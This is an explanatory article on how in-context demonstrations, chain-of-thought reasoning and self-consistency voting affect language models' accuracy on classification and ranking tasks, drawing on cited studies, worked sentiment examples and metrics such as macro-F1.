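# Chain-of-thought, in-context learning and self-consistency for classification and ranking with language models

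## The tasks and the three techniques in brief

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. People give it a prompt, which can be an instruction, a question, a document or a mixture of these, and it continues the text. Much of what people ask for is sorting, such as finding the complaints among ten thousand customer messages or putting the most relevant of a hundred pages at the top of search results. In 2020 the usual way to build a model for such a task was fine-tuning, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe as training an existing model further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. A prompt can do the same job with no further training.

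People use three techniques to get better answers from a language model. In-context learning puts worked examples in the prompt. Chain of thought has the model write out some reasoning before it answers. Self-consistency runs the same prompt several times and keeps the most common answer. All three add text to the prompt or the output, so it matters whether the answers improve enough to justify it.

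### Classification, ranking and interpretation

Text classification assigns a text to categories fixed in advance, called labels. The tasks in *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) range from three labels for tweets (positive, negative, neutral) to sixty for commands to a voice assistant. In a ranking task, the model puts items in order. Only their relative positions matter, so no item needs a correct label of its own. A prompt can present the items singly, in pairs or as a whole list.

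Either kind of task can also be interpretive, meaning that competent readers can defend different answers to the same text. Take this customer message, which someone has to label positive, mixed or negative:

> The blender works, but it took three weeks to arrive.

The three label names alone don't determine which label is correct for this message. Most readers would probably choose mixed. There are also good grounds for negative, since a working blender is the least a buyer expects and the message can be read as a complaint about delivery. Positive is defensible if the shop only wants to know about its products. It is much less ambiguous whether a voice command asks for an alarm or for the weather.

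Vajjala and Shimangaud found what may be the same divide. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 did better on sentiment than a classifier trained on the full labelled data, but worse on the other three tasks. They suggest that the split may be between subjective and topical labels, though they did not test this.

### From token probabilities to a label

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form a distribution (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

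Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. It replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose each label is one token, and after the blender message a model gives 0.55 to "mixed", 0.35 to "negative" and 0.10 to "positive" (invented numbers). Greedy decoding returns "mixed" every time. Sampling at $T = 1$ returns "negative" in about one run out of three. The three probabilities become 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.45, 0.36 and 0.19 at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. The top-k setting restricts sampling to the $k$ most probable tokens.

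Older experiments set these values freely, which is not always possible now. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and top-k, and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0.

A language model can be used to choose a label in two ways. The first is to compare the probabilities of the candidate labels directly, without generating text. Brown and colleagues did this for multiple-choice tasks with GPT-3, the model their paper introduced. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer labels tend to score lower. They therefore mostly compared likelihood per token. On three datasets they got better results by dividing each answer's probability in context by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which corrects for answers that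 are likely regardless of the question. They also gave yes-or-no options meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0.

The second way is to let the model write an answer and then search it for the label. This works with any model, including those whose probabilities the user can't see, but the search can fail. Vajjala and Shimangaud told their models to give no explanation and used extra software to enforce the output format. Some models still added explanations in as many as 10% of cases, which the researchers counted as errors.

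### One message under four prompts

The simplest prompt asks for a direct answer, one with no written reasoning before it:

```
Label the customer message as positive, mixed or negative.
Reply with the label only.

The blender works, but it took three weeks to arrive. →
```

This prompt is zero-shot: it contains an instruction and no examples. (All the prompts and outputs for the blender message here are made up to show the format.)

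**In-context learning** adds demonstrations, each one an input with its correct output:

```
Label the customer message as positive, mixed or negative.
Reply with the label only.

Came a day early and makes great soup. → positive
Lovely colour, but the lid leaks. → mixed
Dead on the second day, and nobody answers my emails. → negative
The blender works, but it took three weeks to arrive. →
```

Brown and colleagues named in-context learning in their 2020 paper on GPT-3 and credited the earlier GPT-2 work with a first attempt at it. The word "learning" is a little misleading, because the model's weights don't change and the demonstrations are just more text for it to continue. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training. They called a prompt few-shot when it held as many demonstrations as would fit within GPT-3's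 limit of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Claude Fable 5.2 can take in a million tokens, so many-shot prompts, with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, are now practical.

**Chain of thought** makes room for reasoning before the label:

```
Label the customer message as positive, mixed or negative.
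First say what the customer likes and dislikes. Then give the label.

The blender works, but it took three weeks to arrive. →
```

A model might reply: "The customer says the blender works, which is mild praise. Three weeks is a long wait, and the customer minds it. There is one good point and one bad one. The label is mixed." The label now depends on the sentences before it, because the model computes each token's probability from all the text so far.

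Chain-of-thought prompting dates from January 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the usual pairs of input and output with triples of input, chain of thought and output. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after a demonstration that gave only the answer, but correctly answered 9 after the same demonstration with its working written out. For most of their arithmetic tests, they wrote eight such demonstrations by hand, and they decoded greedily. Putting the reasoning after the answer did about as well as no reasoning. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce a chain of thought without demonstrations. Gains in arithmetic may not carry over to assigning labels.

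**Self-consistency** keeps the chain-of-thought prompt and samples it several times. Five runs on the blender message might go like this:

| Run | Reasoning, shortened | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The product is fine and the delivery was slow. | mixed |
| 2 | "Works" is faint praise; the point of the message is the delay. | negative |
| 3 | One good thing, then "but", then one bad thing. | mixed |
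| 4 | Content with the blender, annoyed about the wait. | mixed |
| 5 | The weight falls on what follows "but", and that is a complaint. | negative |

The vote is three to two, so the method returns "mixed", with an agreement of 60%. The reasoning plays no part in the count.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method in March 2022. They prompted for a chain of thought, sampled a set of outputs where earlier work had decoded one greedily, and took the most frequent final answer. With $m$ sampled answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the result is

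$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when run $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. This is a plurality vote: the winner needs the most votes and may have fewer than half. They sampled 40 outputs per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, and for arithmetic they read off the first number after "The answer is". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

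Wang and colleagues hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. This is plausible for arithmetic, where there are endless wrong numbers. With three labels, there are only two wrong answers, so it's less obvious that mistakes will split the vote. Self-consistency also needs a fixed set of answers to count, though Wang and colleagues thought it could extend to free text, given a good measure of whether two texts agree.

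### Reasoning as a default setting

In 2022, users asked models for a chain of thought. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without being asked, and reasoning mode is the setting in which such a model reasons before it answers. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) defines hybrid thinking as an interface where one model can either reason at length or give a short direct answer, and the user chooses by adding a control token to the query.

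On the newest commercial models, the user often can't choose whether the model reasons. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, reasoning is on by default in Claude 5 and later models, and it can't be turned off in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI has a scale of reasoning effort from "none" to "max" and lists classification among the common uses of "none", but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't accept that value. (OpenAI uses "reasoning mode" to mean the choice between standard and pro processing.) Google's *Gemini thinking* covers twelve models in the 2.5 and 3 series, eleven of which reason by default. Gemini 3.8 Flash has low, medium and high reasoning levels, but its reasoning can't be turned off.

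This changes what we can conclude about current models from the older experiments. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the direct-answer prompt on Fable 5.2 as Wei and colleagues ran it. Anthropic found that an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" does not stop the model from reasoning at medium effort or above. The reasoning also counts toward the limit on output length, so a developer who sets the limit just high enough for a one-word label may get no label. Users cannot read the full reasoning, because Anthropic returns a summary or an empty field and may refuse a request to write the internal reasoning into the reply.

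Turning off a model's reasoning, where that is possible, does not reliably produce a direct answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning off, or down to its minimum, in six models and had another model judge whether the visible text before the answer still contained a step of inference. They found such a step in about 5% of responses to yes-or-no questions, 46% for multiple choice and nearly all for open-ended questions. Adding an instruction to answer without any reasoning cut the first two figures to 0.1% and 5%, but the third only to 62%. Choosing a label from a short list most resembles multiple choice, where the share of responses that contained only the answer ranged from near zero to 95% across the models with reasoning off.

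Training seems to be part of the cause. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) trained three models from one base: one on reasoning data, one on direct answers and one on both. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on both was more accurate and wrote much longer outputs than the one trained only on direct answers. A comparison of a model "with" and "without" reasoning can therefore understate the difference if some reasoning still appears in the "without" condition, so the experimenter has to check the outputs as well as the setting.

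### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of items that get the correct label. It can look good when a classifier does badly on a rare label. Suppose a shop has 100 messages with known labels, 80 of them positive, and a model sorts them as follows:

| Correct label | Model says positive | Model says mixed | Model says negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| positive | 78 | 1 | 1 | 80 |
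| mixed | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| negative | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 |

The model gets 78 + 2 + 7 = 87 messages right, an accuracy of 87%. Yet it finds only two of the ten mixed messages.

Macro-F1 picks this up. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the items with that label that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

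For "mixed", precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/10, which gives an F1 of 0.29. The same calculation gives 0.93 for "positive" and 0.74 for "negative". Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these three scores, here 0.65, so the ten mixed messages count as much as the eighty positive ones. A model that called every message positive would have an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.30.

The two measures can also rank two prompts differently. Suppose a second prompt sorts the positive messages 68, 10 and 2 across the same columns, the mixed ones 1, 8 and 1, and the negative ones 0, 2 and 8. Its accuracy is lower (84%), but its macro-F1 is higher (0.74). The better choice depends on how much the shop cares about finding the mixed messages. Such reversals are not necessarily common. Vajjala and Shimangaud used four tasks, two of them with uneven labels, and reported only accuracy because both measures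 ranked the competing methods in the same order every time.

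## Examples in the prompt

A model has labeling biases even without demonstrations. It may label a customer message "mixed" whenever the word "but" appears, or almost never choose "negative". Demonstrations act on these biases, so it helps to treat one model as two classifiers, as Krishna Kumar does in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025). The zero-shot classifier $f_0(x)$ labels a text $x$ from the instruction alone, while the in-context classifier $f(x; S)$ uses the same instruction and a set of demonstrations $S$. Running both on the same texts shows how many labels the demonstrations changed and whether the changes were improvements.

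Krishna Kumar made this comparison on eight datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, eight correct demonstrations raised average accuracy from 69.5% to 79.3%, but the effect varied widely between datasets. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from movie reviews, accuracy rose from 90.4% to 92.5%, and the model kept its zero-shot label for 89.8% of the sentences. On pairs of questions that might be paraphrases, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4%. On another paraphrase dataset, it fell from 69.2% to 64.6%.

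Krishna Kumar concludes that demonstrations refine the zero-shot classifier rather than replace it. This fits the results for movie reviews but not for question pairs, where only 34.9% of the in-context labels matched the zero-shot ones and about two thirds of the correct labels were new.

### What demonstrations convey

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that scores fell only slightly when the correct labels in a prompt's demonstrations were replaced with labels drawn at random from the label set. The experiments used 16 demonstrations per prompt and tested six models of that period, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. When every label was wrong, one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10% on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

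Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, most of the models they tested lost 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the label names with random English words, models that predicted a label from a text lost 5 to 16 points. Models that instead compared how probable the text was given each label lost 0 to 2 points, presumably because they never have to produce a label. Format also mattered, since texts paired with random words worked better than texts with no labels. These results suggest that models mostly use demonstrations to identify what kind of text to expect and which answers are available.

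Random labels are a fairly gentle test, though. In a task with two labels, half of them are correct by chance, so they don't point towards another rule as reversed labels do. Krishna Kumar marked every positive review in the demonstrations as negative and every negative one as positive. After eight of these demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 47.4% of SST-2 sentences correctly and followed the reversed rule on the other 52.6%, which is close to chance under either rule. On news topics, 43.9% of its labels were correct and 20.8% followed the reversed rule, so about a third fitted neither.

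The paper's headline result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but any model would score zero, even one that had learned the reversed rule perfectly. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed label, and no answer can match both. The result therefore does not support Krishna Kumar's conclusion that models of this size cannot flip their labels.

The accuracy figures support a weaker claim, that eight reversed demonstrations were enough to destroy the ordinary use of the labels but not enough to establish the reversed one. On the sentiment tasks, one reversed demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by over 40. Krishna Kumar tested no more than eight, so we don't know whether fifty would have completed the reversal. Model size also seems to matter. Krishna Kumar cites Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), who found that models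 as large as GPT-3 can eventually adopt reversed labels.

One theory makes sense of much of this. It treats the model as if it were weighing hypotheses about which task it faces. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, write the prediction for a text $x$ after demonstrations $D$ as

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \int p(y \mid x, h)\, q(h \mid D)\, dh$$

where $h$ is a hypothesis about the task and $q(h \mid D)$ is the weight it has after the demonstrations. Take just two hypotheses, "the labels have their usual meaning" and "the labels are reversed". Suppose the usual meaning starts a million to one ahead, and each example is 19 times as likely under the hypothesis it fits as under the other (invented numbers). Sixteen random labels include about eight for each side, so the odds hardly move. That would explain the result of Min and colleagues. Reversed labels all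 count for the same side. Five of them multiply the odds by $19^5$, about 2.5 million, which already puts the reversed hypothesis ahead. After eight it leads by about 17,000 to one.

An ideal reasoner with those starting odds would therefore have switched completely by the eighth example, but Llama 3.1 8B stopped halfway. Either its starting odds favor the usual meanings far more strongly, or it doesn't combine evidence as an ideal reasoner would. Krishna Kumar cites Falck and colleagues (2024) in support of the second possibility. A rival theory holds that the network imitates a few steps of training as it processes the demonstrations. According to Krishna Kumar, both theories often treat labels as arbitrary symbols, which is hard to reconcile with how strongly the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative" persisted in the models.

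Meaningless labels offer a cleaner test of whether models learn from the pairing of examples with labels. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, used a dataset that sorts requests by what the user wants and renamed its labels "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on, so that models could not rely on the meaning of the label names. Accuracy was lower than with the original labels, but it still rose with the number of demonstrations, along much the same curve. That improvement must have come from the pairings. Milios and colleagues also shuffled the labels among the demonstrations and concluded, contrary to Min and colleagues, that correct pairing matters, to a degree that varies with the dataset.

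I suspect the number of labels explains part of the disagreement.

With two or three familiar labels, a model may only need to recognise the task, and almost any demonstrations will do for that. But if there are dozens of similar labels, the model can't tell from the names alone which label fits each request.

### When correct demonstrations do harm

Correct demonstrations can make a model perform worse. Qiu and colleagues put 32 labelled movie-review sentences in the prompt. They edited some of them to change the sentiment and updated the labels to match, so every demonstration was still correct. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and its label changed from positive to negative. They then tested the models on unedited sentences. The percentages at the head of the table show how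 many of the demonstrations they edited. For the last column, they replaced the text of every demonstration with a neutral fact, such as "The sun rises in the east."

| Model | No demonstrations | 0% edited | 50% edited | 100% edited | Neutral facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
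| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

For the four smaller models, 32 correct but unusual examples lowered scores more than 32 filler sentences did. Most of the drop came only when few or no ordinary examples remained. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were barely affected, but the test was easy for them. It also seems to have been small, since the zero-shot scores are all multiples of 1/110, which suggests 110 sentences.

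Qiu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, on edited sentences. Llama 2 7B labelled 93.6% of these correctly with no demonstrations, 48.0% with 32 ordinary demonstrations and 88.7% with 32 edited ones. Qwen2.5 32B scored 79.1%, 37.3% and 99.2% in the same three conditions. So the harm usually comes from a mismatch between the demonstrations and the texts to be labelled. The exceptions were the 2B versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, which did even worse on edited sentences when the demonstrations were edited too.

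In terms of the theory above, the demonstrations shift the model towards a wrong hypothesis about what the inputs are like. A cruder possible explanation is that the model partly copies the label of whichever demonstration looks most like the new text. "I can say" and "I can't say" look almost the same but lead to opposite labels, so copying would fail in just these cases. Copying would also explain why Qiu and colleagues found that edits which changed more of the wording did less damage, at least when they edited only some of the demonstrations. Neither explanation accounts for the results from the two 2B models.

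Either way, nobody can judge a demonstration by checking its label alone. Qiu and colleagues define the usefulness of demonstration $i$ as

$$U_i = R(D \setminus i) - R(D)$$

where $R$ is the error rate on the texts of interest, first without the demonstration and then with it. If the error rate is 12% without it and 10% with it, its usefulness is 2 points. The same demonstration can have a negative value in another prompt or on another set of texts.

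### Moving the line between labels

Demonstrations can also change how readily a model uses a label. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked three models to identify Turkish light verb constructions, in which the verb has lost most of its own meaning. For example, *ilham vermek*, literally "to give inspiration", means "to inspire", whereas *kalem vermek* just means "to give a pen". They wrote 49 sentences with such constructions and 98 without. The table gives the number of constructions each model found, followed by its false alarms.

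| Model | No examples | One pair of examples per verb pattern | Richer set of examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 found, 3 false | 41 found, 18 false | 42 found, 16 false |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6 found, 11 false | 24 found, 2 false | 35 found, 7 false |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 found, 3 false | 43 found, 61 false | 43 found, 43 false |

With no examples, all three models answered "no" almost every time. Adding examples corrected this, but Llama 3.1 8B then answered "yes" too often, giving false positives on 61 of 98 negative cases. Its accuracy hardly reflects these changes. It was 64.6% with no examples and 66.7% with the richer set, and always answering "no" would also give 66.7%. Macro-F1, calculated from the same counts, rises from 0.39 to 0.66.

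Karakaş and Şimşek interpret the results as a shift in the models' decision boundary, the point at which they switch from "no" to "yes", rather than a uniform improvement in understanding the constructions. This seems to understate the improvement in GPT-OSS-20B, which found 39 more constructions and raised 13 more false alarms. If it had only answered "yes" more often, without telling the sentences apart, it would have raised about two additional false alarms for each additional construction it found.

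For an interpretive task, moving the line can be the whole purpose of the examples. Suppose the shop wants "positive" for any message whose writer is happy with the product, whatever happened to the delivery. Two demonstrations of this kind would tell the model how to label the blender message:

```
Great kettle. The courier left it in the rain. → positive
Arrived overnight, but it trips the fuse every time. → negative
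```

The shop could also state the rule in the instruction. The examples add the cases near the line, which rules tend to leave vague.

### Correcting a lean towards one label

Demonstrations shift a model's answers in some unwanted ways. Krishna Kumar lists three biases that Zhao and colleagues described in 2021. A model tends to favour the label that occurs most often among the demonstrations, the label of the last few demonstrations, and label names that are common words.

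Where the label probabilities are available, there is a simple correction, which Zhao and colleagues called contextual calibration. Keep the instruction and the demonstrations, put a text with no content such as "N/A" in place of the message, and record the probability of each label. Any preference that shows up here can't come from the message. Then divide:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p(y \mid D, x)}{p(y \mid D, \text{"N/A"})}$$

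Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 and "negative" 0.30 when the input is "N/A", and 0.60 and 0.40 when the input is a real message. Without correction, the message is labeled "positive". Dividing each label's probability for the message by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for "negative", so the corrected label is "negative". With two labels, this correction raises the probability threshold for "positive" from 0.50 to 0.70.

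This resembles the correction Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3, which divided an answer's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:". But here the demonstrations stay in the prompt for both measurements, so the correction also removes the bias they cause.

The correction assumes that a blank message should favour no label. If 80 of every 100 messages are positive, some lean towards "positive" is justified, and removing it may lower overall accuracy even as it helps with the rarer labels. The correction also applies the same adjustment to every text, so it can't fix a model that scores the wrong messages highest.

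### How many demonstrations

With few labels, the benefit levels off early. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight demonstrations. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) had models decide which articles belonged in each of 15 reviews of drug classes. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model scores relevant articles above the rest and reaches 1 for a perfect ordering. The average was 0.363 with no examples, 0.428 with one, 0.452 with two, 0.468 with three and 0.466 with four.

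Ten demonstrations can cover at most ten labels, so a model choosing among 77 sees no example of most of them. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) increased the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 on five datasets with 6 to 151 labels. Accuracy rose by an average of 36.8 points for a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token context window. They allowed the models to output only valid labels, so the gain can't come merely from learning how the labels are spelled.

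Bertsch and colleagues also tested why so many examples help. A thousand demonstrations might let a model work out a better general rule, or they might just be more likely to include one that resembles the new text. To separate these explanations, they restricted the model's attention, which determines the parts of the prompt it can use at each point. When processing each demonstration, the model could use only a small group of nearby ones and the group at the start of the prompt, but it could still use all of them when processing the new text. On the banking dataset Banking-77, groups of 50 were enough to recover 95% of normal performance. This favours the second explanation, since the model needed access to many examples but had little need to connect distant ones. Groups smaller than ten brought performance close to zero, so some comparison between neighbours is necessary.

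More examples don't always help. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongICLBench*, tested 15 models on datasets with 28 to 174 labels, adding examples in rounds of one per label. On Banking-77, GPT-4 Turbo improved from 73.5% with one example per label to 84.4% with five, while Claude 3 Opus fell from 60.0% to 26.0%. The hardest task was to choose which of 174 connecting words or phrases joins two sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, but fell from 14.0% with one example per label to 2.8% with five. The other models scored close to chance, while a fine-tuned model scored 87.4%.

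Li and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in handling long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues point out that accuracy on the connecting words is near zero with short prompts too. If so, prompt length can't be the main problem, although it may explain why Gemini got worse.

These models are old, and their scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do with the same prompts. The strongest models of 2024 already behaved differently from the small ones. When Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples of a task with 151 labels, accuracy levelled off early. Some of the improvement came from the models producing fewer labels that weren't among the 151, which software can prevent without any examples.

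The Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 results suggest that demonstrations often have less room to improve performance. Several of these models labelled every ordinary review sentence correctly without demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues used a harder task, deciding whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given some facts. Eight demonstrations with written reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B from 82.0% to 87.1% but lowered Gemma 4 31B from 87.3% to 85.9%.

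### Which demonstrations

If models draw mainly on the examples that resemble the new text, putting those examples in the prompt should improve results. Software can find them by searching a pool of labelled texts for each new text. In the study of drug reviews, three similar examples gave an average of 0.468, while three random ones gave 0.357, slightly worse than no examples. Proboszcz and Cichosz also tried requiring every prompt to contain one relevant article and two irrelevant ones, which lowered the average to 0.384. A likely reason is that the labels of the most similar articles help indicate the new article's label, and a fixed mixture removes that information.

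Proboszcz and Cichosz put three examples in each prompt, but across all the prompts they used about 80% of their labelled training articles. Someone who has labelled only a handful of articles can't expect the same benefit.

Searching for similar examples helps less as the prompt grows. On Banking-77, Bertsch and colleagues found that similar examples beat random ones by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example, and by 4.9 points when it held 1,500. The software can also process a large random set once and reuse it for every text, whereas examples chosen by search change each time and have to be processed again.

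Similarity is also less useful for some kinds of label. Milios and colleagues tried copying the label of the most similar example, without using a language model. On Banking-77, with ten labelled examples per label, this was right 85.4% of the time. Llama 2 7B with 20 similar examples in its prompt reached 89.5%, so the language model added only about four points. On GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled with emotions such as amusement and approval, copying gave a macro-F1 of 0.11, against 0.38 for Llama 2 70B. Replacing the similar examples with others that had the same labels made almost no difference on GoEmotions but hurt performance on the requests dataset. Two people who write to their bank about a lost card probably want the same thing, but two comments about the same subject can easily express different emotions.

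A more direct approach is to ask which examples raise the probability of the correct answer. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Select In-Context Demonstration Preferred by Large Language Model*, scored each candidate demonstration $(x_k, y_k)$ for a training text $x$ with known label $y$ by

$$s_k = P(y \mid (x_k, y_k), x)$$

and used the scores to train a selector for new texts. They found that for most texts, most of the candidates were no help. With Llama 7B and eight demonstrations, their selector beat a search by similarity by more than 5 points on three datasets, which covered paraphrase, yes-or-no questions and whether one sentence follows from another. The method needs a good deal of labelled data and extra training. For someone who chose prompting to avoid both, a similarity search is probably the better bargain.

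### The order of the demonstrations

Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that reordering the demonstrations in a prompt can change the labels a model predicts. Bertsch and colleagues later shuffled the demonstrations and found that the share of predictions that changed was less than half as large with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10.

Grouping demonstrations by label reliably hurts performance. When Bertsch and colleagues sorted 1,169 demonstrations this way, another version of Llama 2 lost 25.7 points on the task with 151 labels. Li and colleagues grouped 123 examples by label in a task about relations between people, places and organisations, and GPT-4 Turbo lost 20.3 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 22.3. This is an easy mistake to make, because labelled data often comes out of a spreadsheet or database already sorted by label, but a simple shuffle removes the grouping.

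Evidence about the best position for the most useful examples is less consistent. Milios and colleagues found that putting the most similar example last, right before the new text, worked better than putting it first in every comparison. OPT 13B gained 12 points on Banking-77, while the much larger LLaMA 65B gained under 3. Proboszcz and Cichosz put the most similar examples first and did not test the alternative, so their models might have done even better with those examples last.

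Qiu and colleagues varied the position of their edited examples and found no general rule. With 24 of the 32 demonstrations edited, Llama 2 7B scored 81.1% when the edited ones came first and 77.5% when they came last. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.4% and 97.1%, so the early examples mattered more for that model. Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% either way. Anyone using a small model would have to test the order on that model.

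### Prompting or fine-tuning

Labelled examples can be put in a model's prompt or used to train a model, and which works better depends mostly on how many examples there are. With five examples for each of the 77 banking labels, Milios and colleagues got 89.0% from Llama 2 70B with examples in the prompt and 81.5% from DeBERTa, a smaller model that they fine-tuned on the same examples. With ten per label, the gap narrowed, with Llama 2 at 92.1% and DeBERTa at 88.4%.

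Bertsch and colleagues compared demonstrations in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same Llama 2 model. Demonstrations generally worked better when examples were scarce. On most datasets, full fine-tuning on far more examples than the prompt could hold gave the best results. The exception was the dataset with 151 labels, where fine-tuning never outperformed demonstrations when both used the same number of examples.

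On the specialised tasks, fine-tuned models and even much older methods do about as well as prompted models, or better. For the drug reviews, the best prompts came close to an average of 0.5. Fine-tuned models scored 0.5, and so did naïve Bayes, a decades-old method based on counting words. A tuned random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.55. In the Turkish study, the fine-tuned model BERTurk labelled 127 of the 147 sentences correctly, and Qwen2.5 14B labelled 126 correctly when prompted with the richer set of examples. BERTurk had trained on tens of thousands of sentences. Karakaş and Şimşek derived the labels for those sentences from existing grammatical annotations, and the labels didn't quite match the definition in the test.

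Fine-tuning is cheaper to run, because with a thousand demonstrations in the prompt, the model must process all of them for every message. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 for this reason alone. But a fine-tuned model is tied to the labels it learned. If the shop later decides to count late deliveries as negative, it can change a prompt in minutes, while a fine-tuned classifier needs relabelled data and retraining.

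## Reasoning before choosing a label

Demonstrations give a model more text to read before it answers. With chain of thought, the model writes the extra text itself. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, describe this as two draws. The model samples some reasoning $z$ given the input $x$, then a label $y$ given both:

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, z)$$

Over many runs, the chance of a label is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

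$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model weighs the working blender against the long wait in 60% of runs on the blender message, and then answers "mixed" 95% of the time and "negative" 5% of the time. In the other 40%, it treats the message as a complaint about delivery and answers "negative" 95% of the time and "mixed" 5%. It therefore answers "mixed" in 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59% of runs. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the reasoning, and the label is almost settled once the model has written down a reading of the message. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the label's probability as a score.

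### How reasoning can help or harm

A model has to produce a one-word answer in a single pass through the network. When it reasons first, it makes many passes, and each intermediate result becomes input for the next. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two small models on 25 tasks, with and without reasoning. On multi-step arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B got almost no problems right when it answered directly and 66% right when it reasoned first.

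Other tasks have no intermediate results to write down. When the models reasoned before choosing the film most similar to four others, Llama's accuracy fell from 63% to 53% and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 66% to 60%. Both models also got worse at picking the funniest alteration of a name. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that the reasoning adds no useful computation on these tasks and may lead the model away from its original answer.

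Reasoning before choosing a label can correct a mistake or introduce one. Guo and colleagues give examples of both from a dataset that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. A direct answer labelled "What is the deepest lake in the US?" as "entity", and reasoning corrected this to "location". But reasoning also changed the label for "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" from "human", the correct label in the dataset, to "description". "Description" is defensible, since the question does ask for a description of somebody, but the people who labelled the data used a different convention, which can't be worked out by reasoning about the question.

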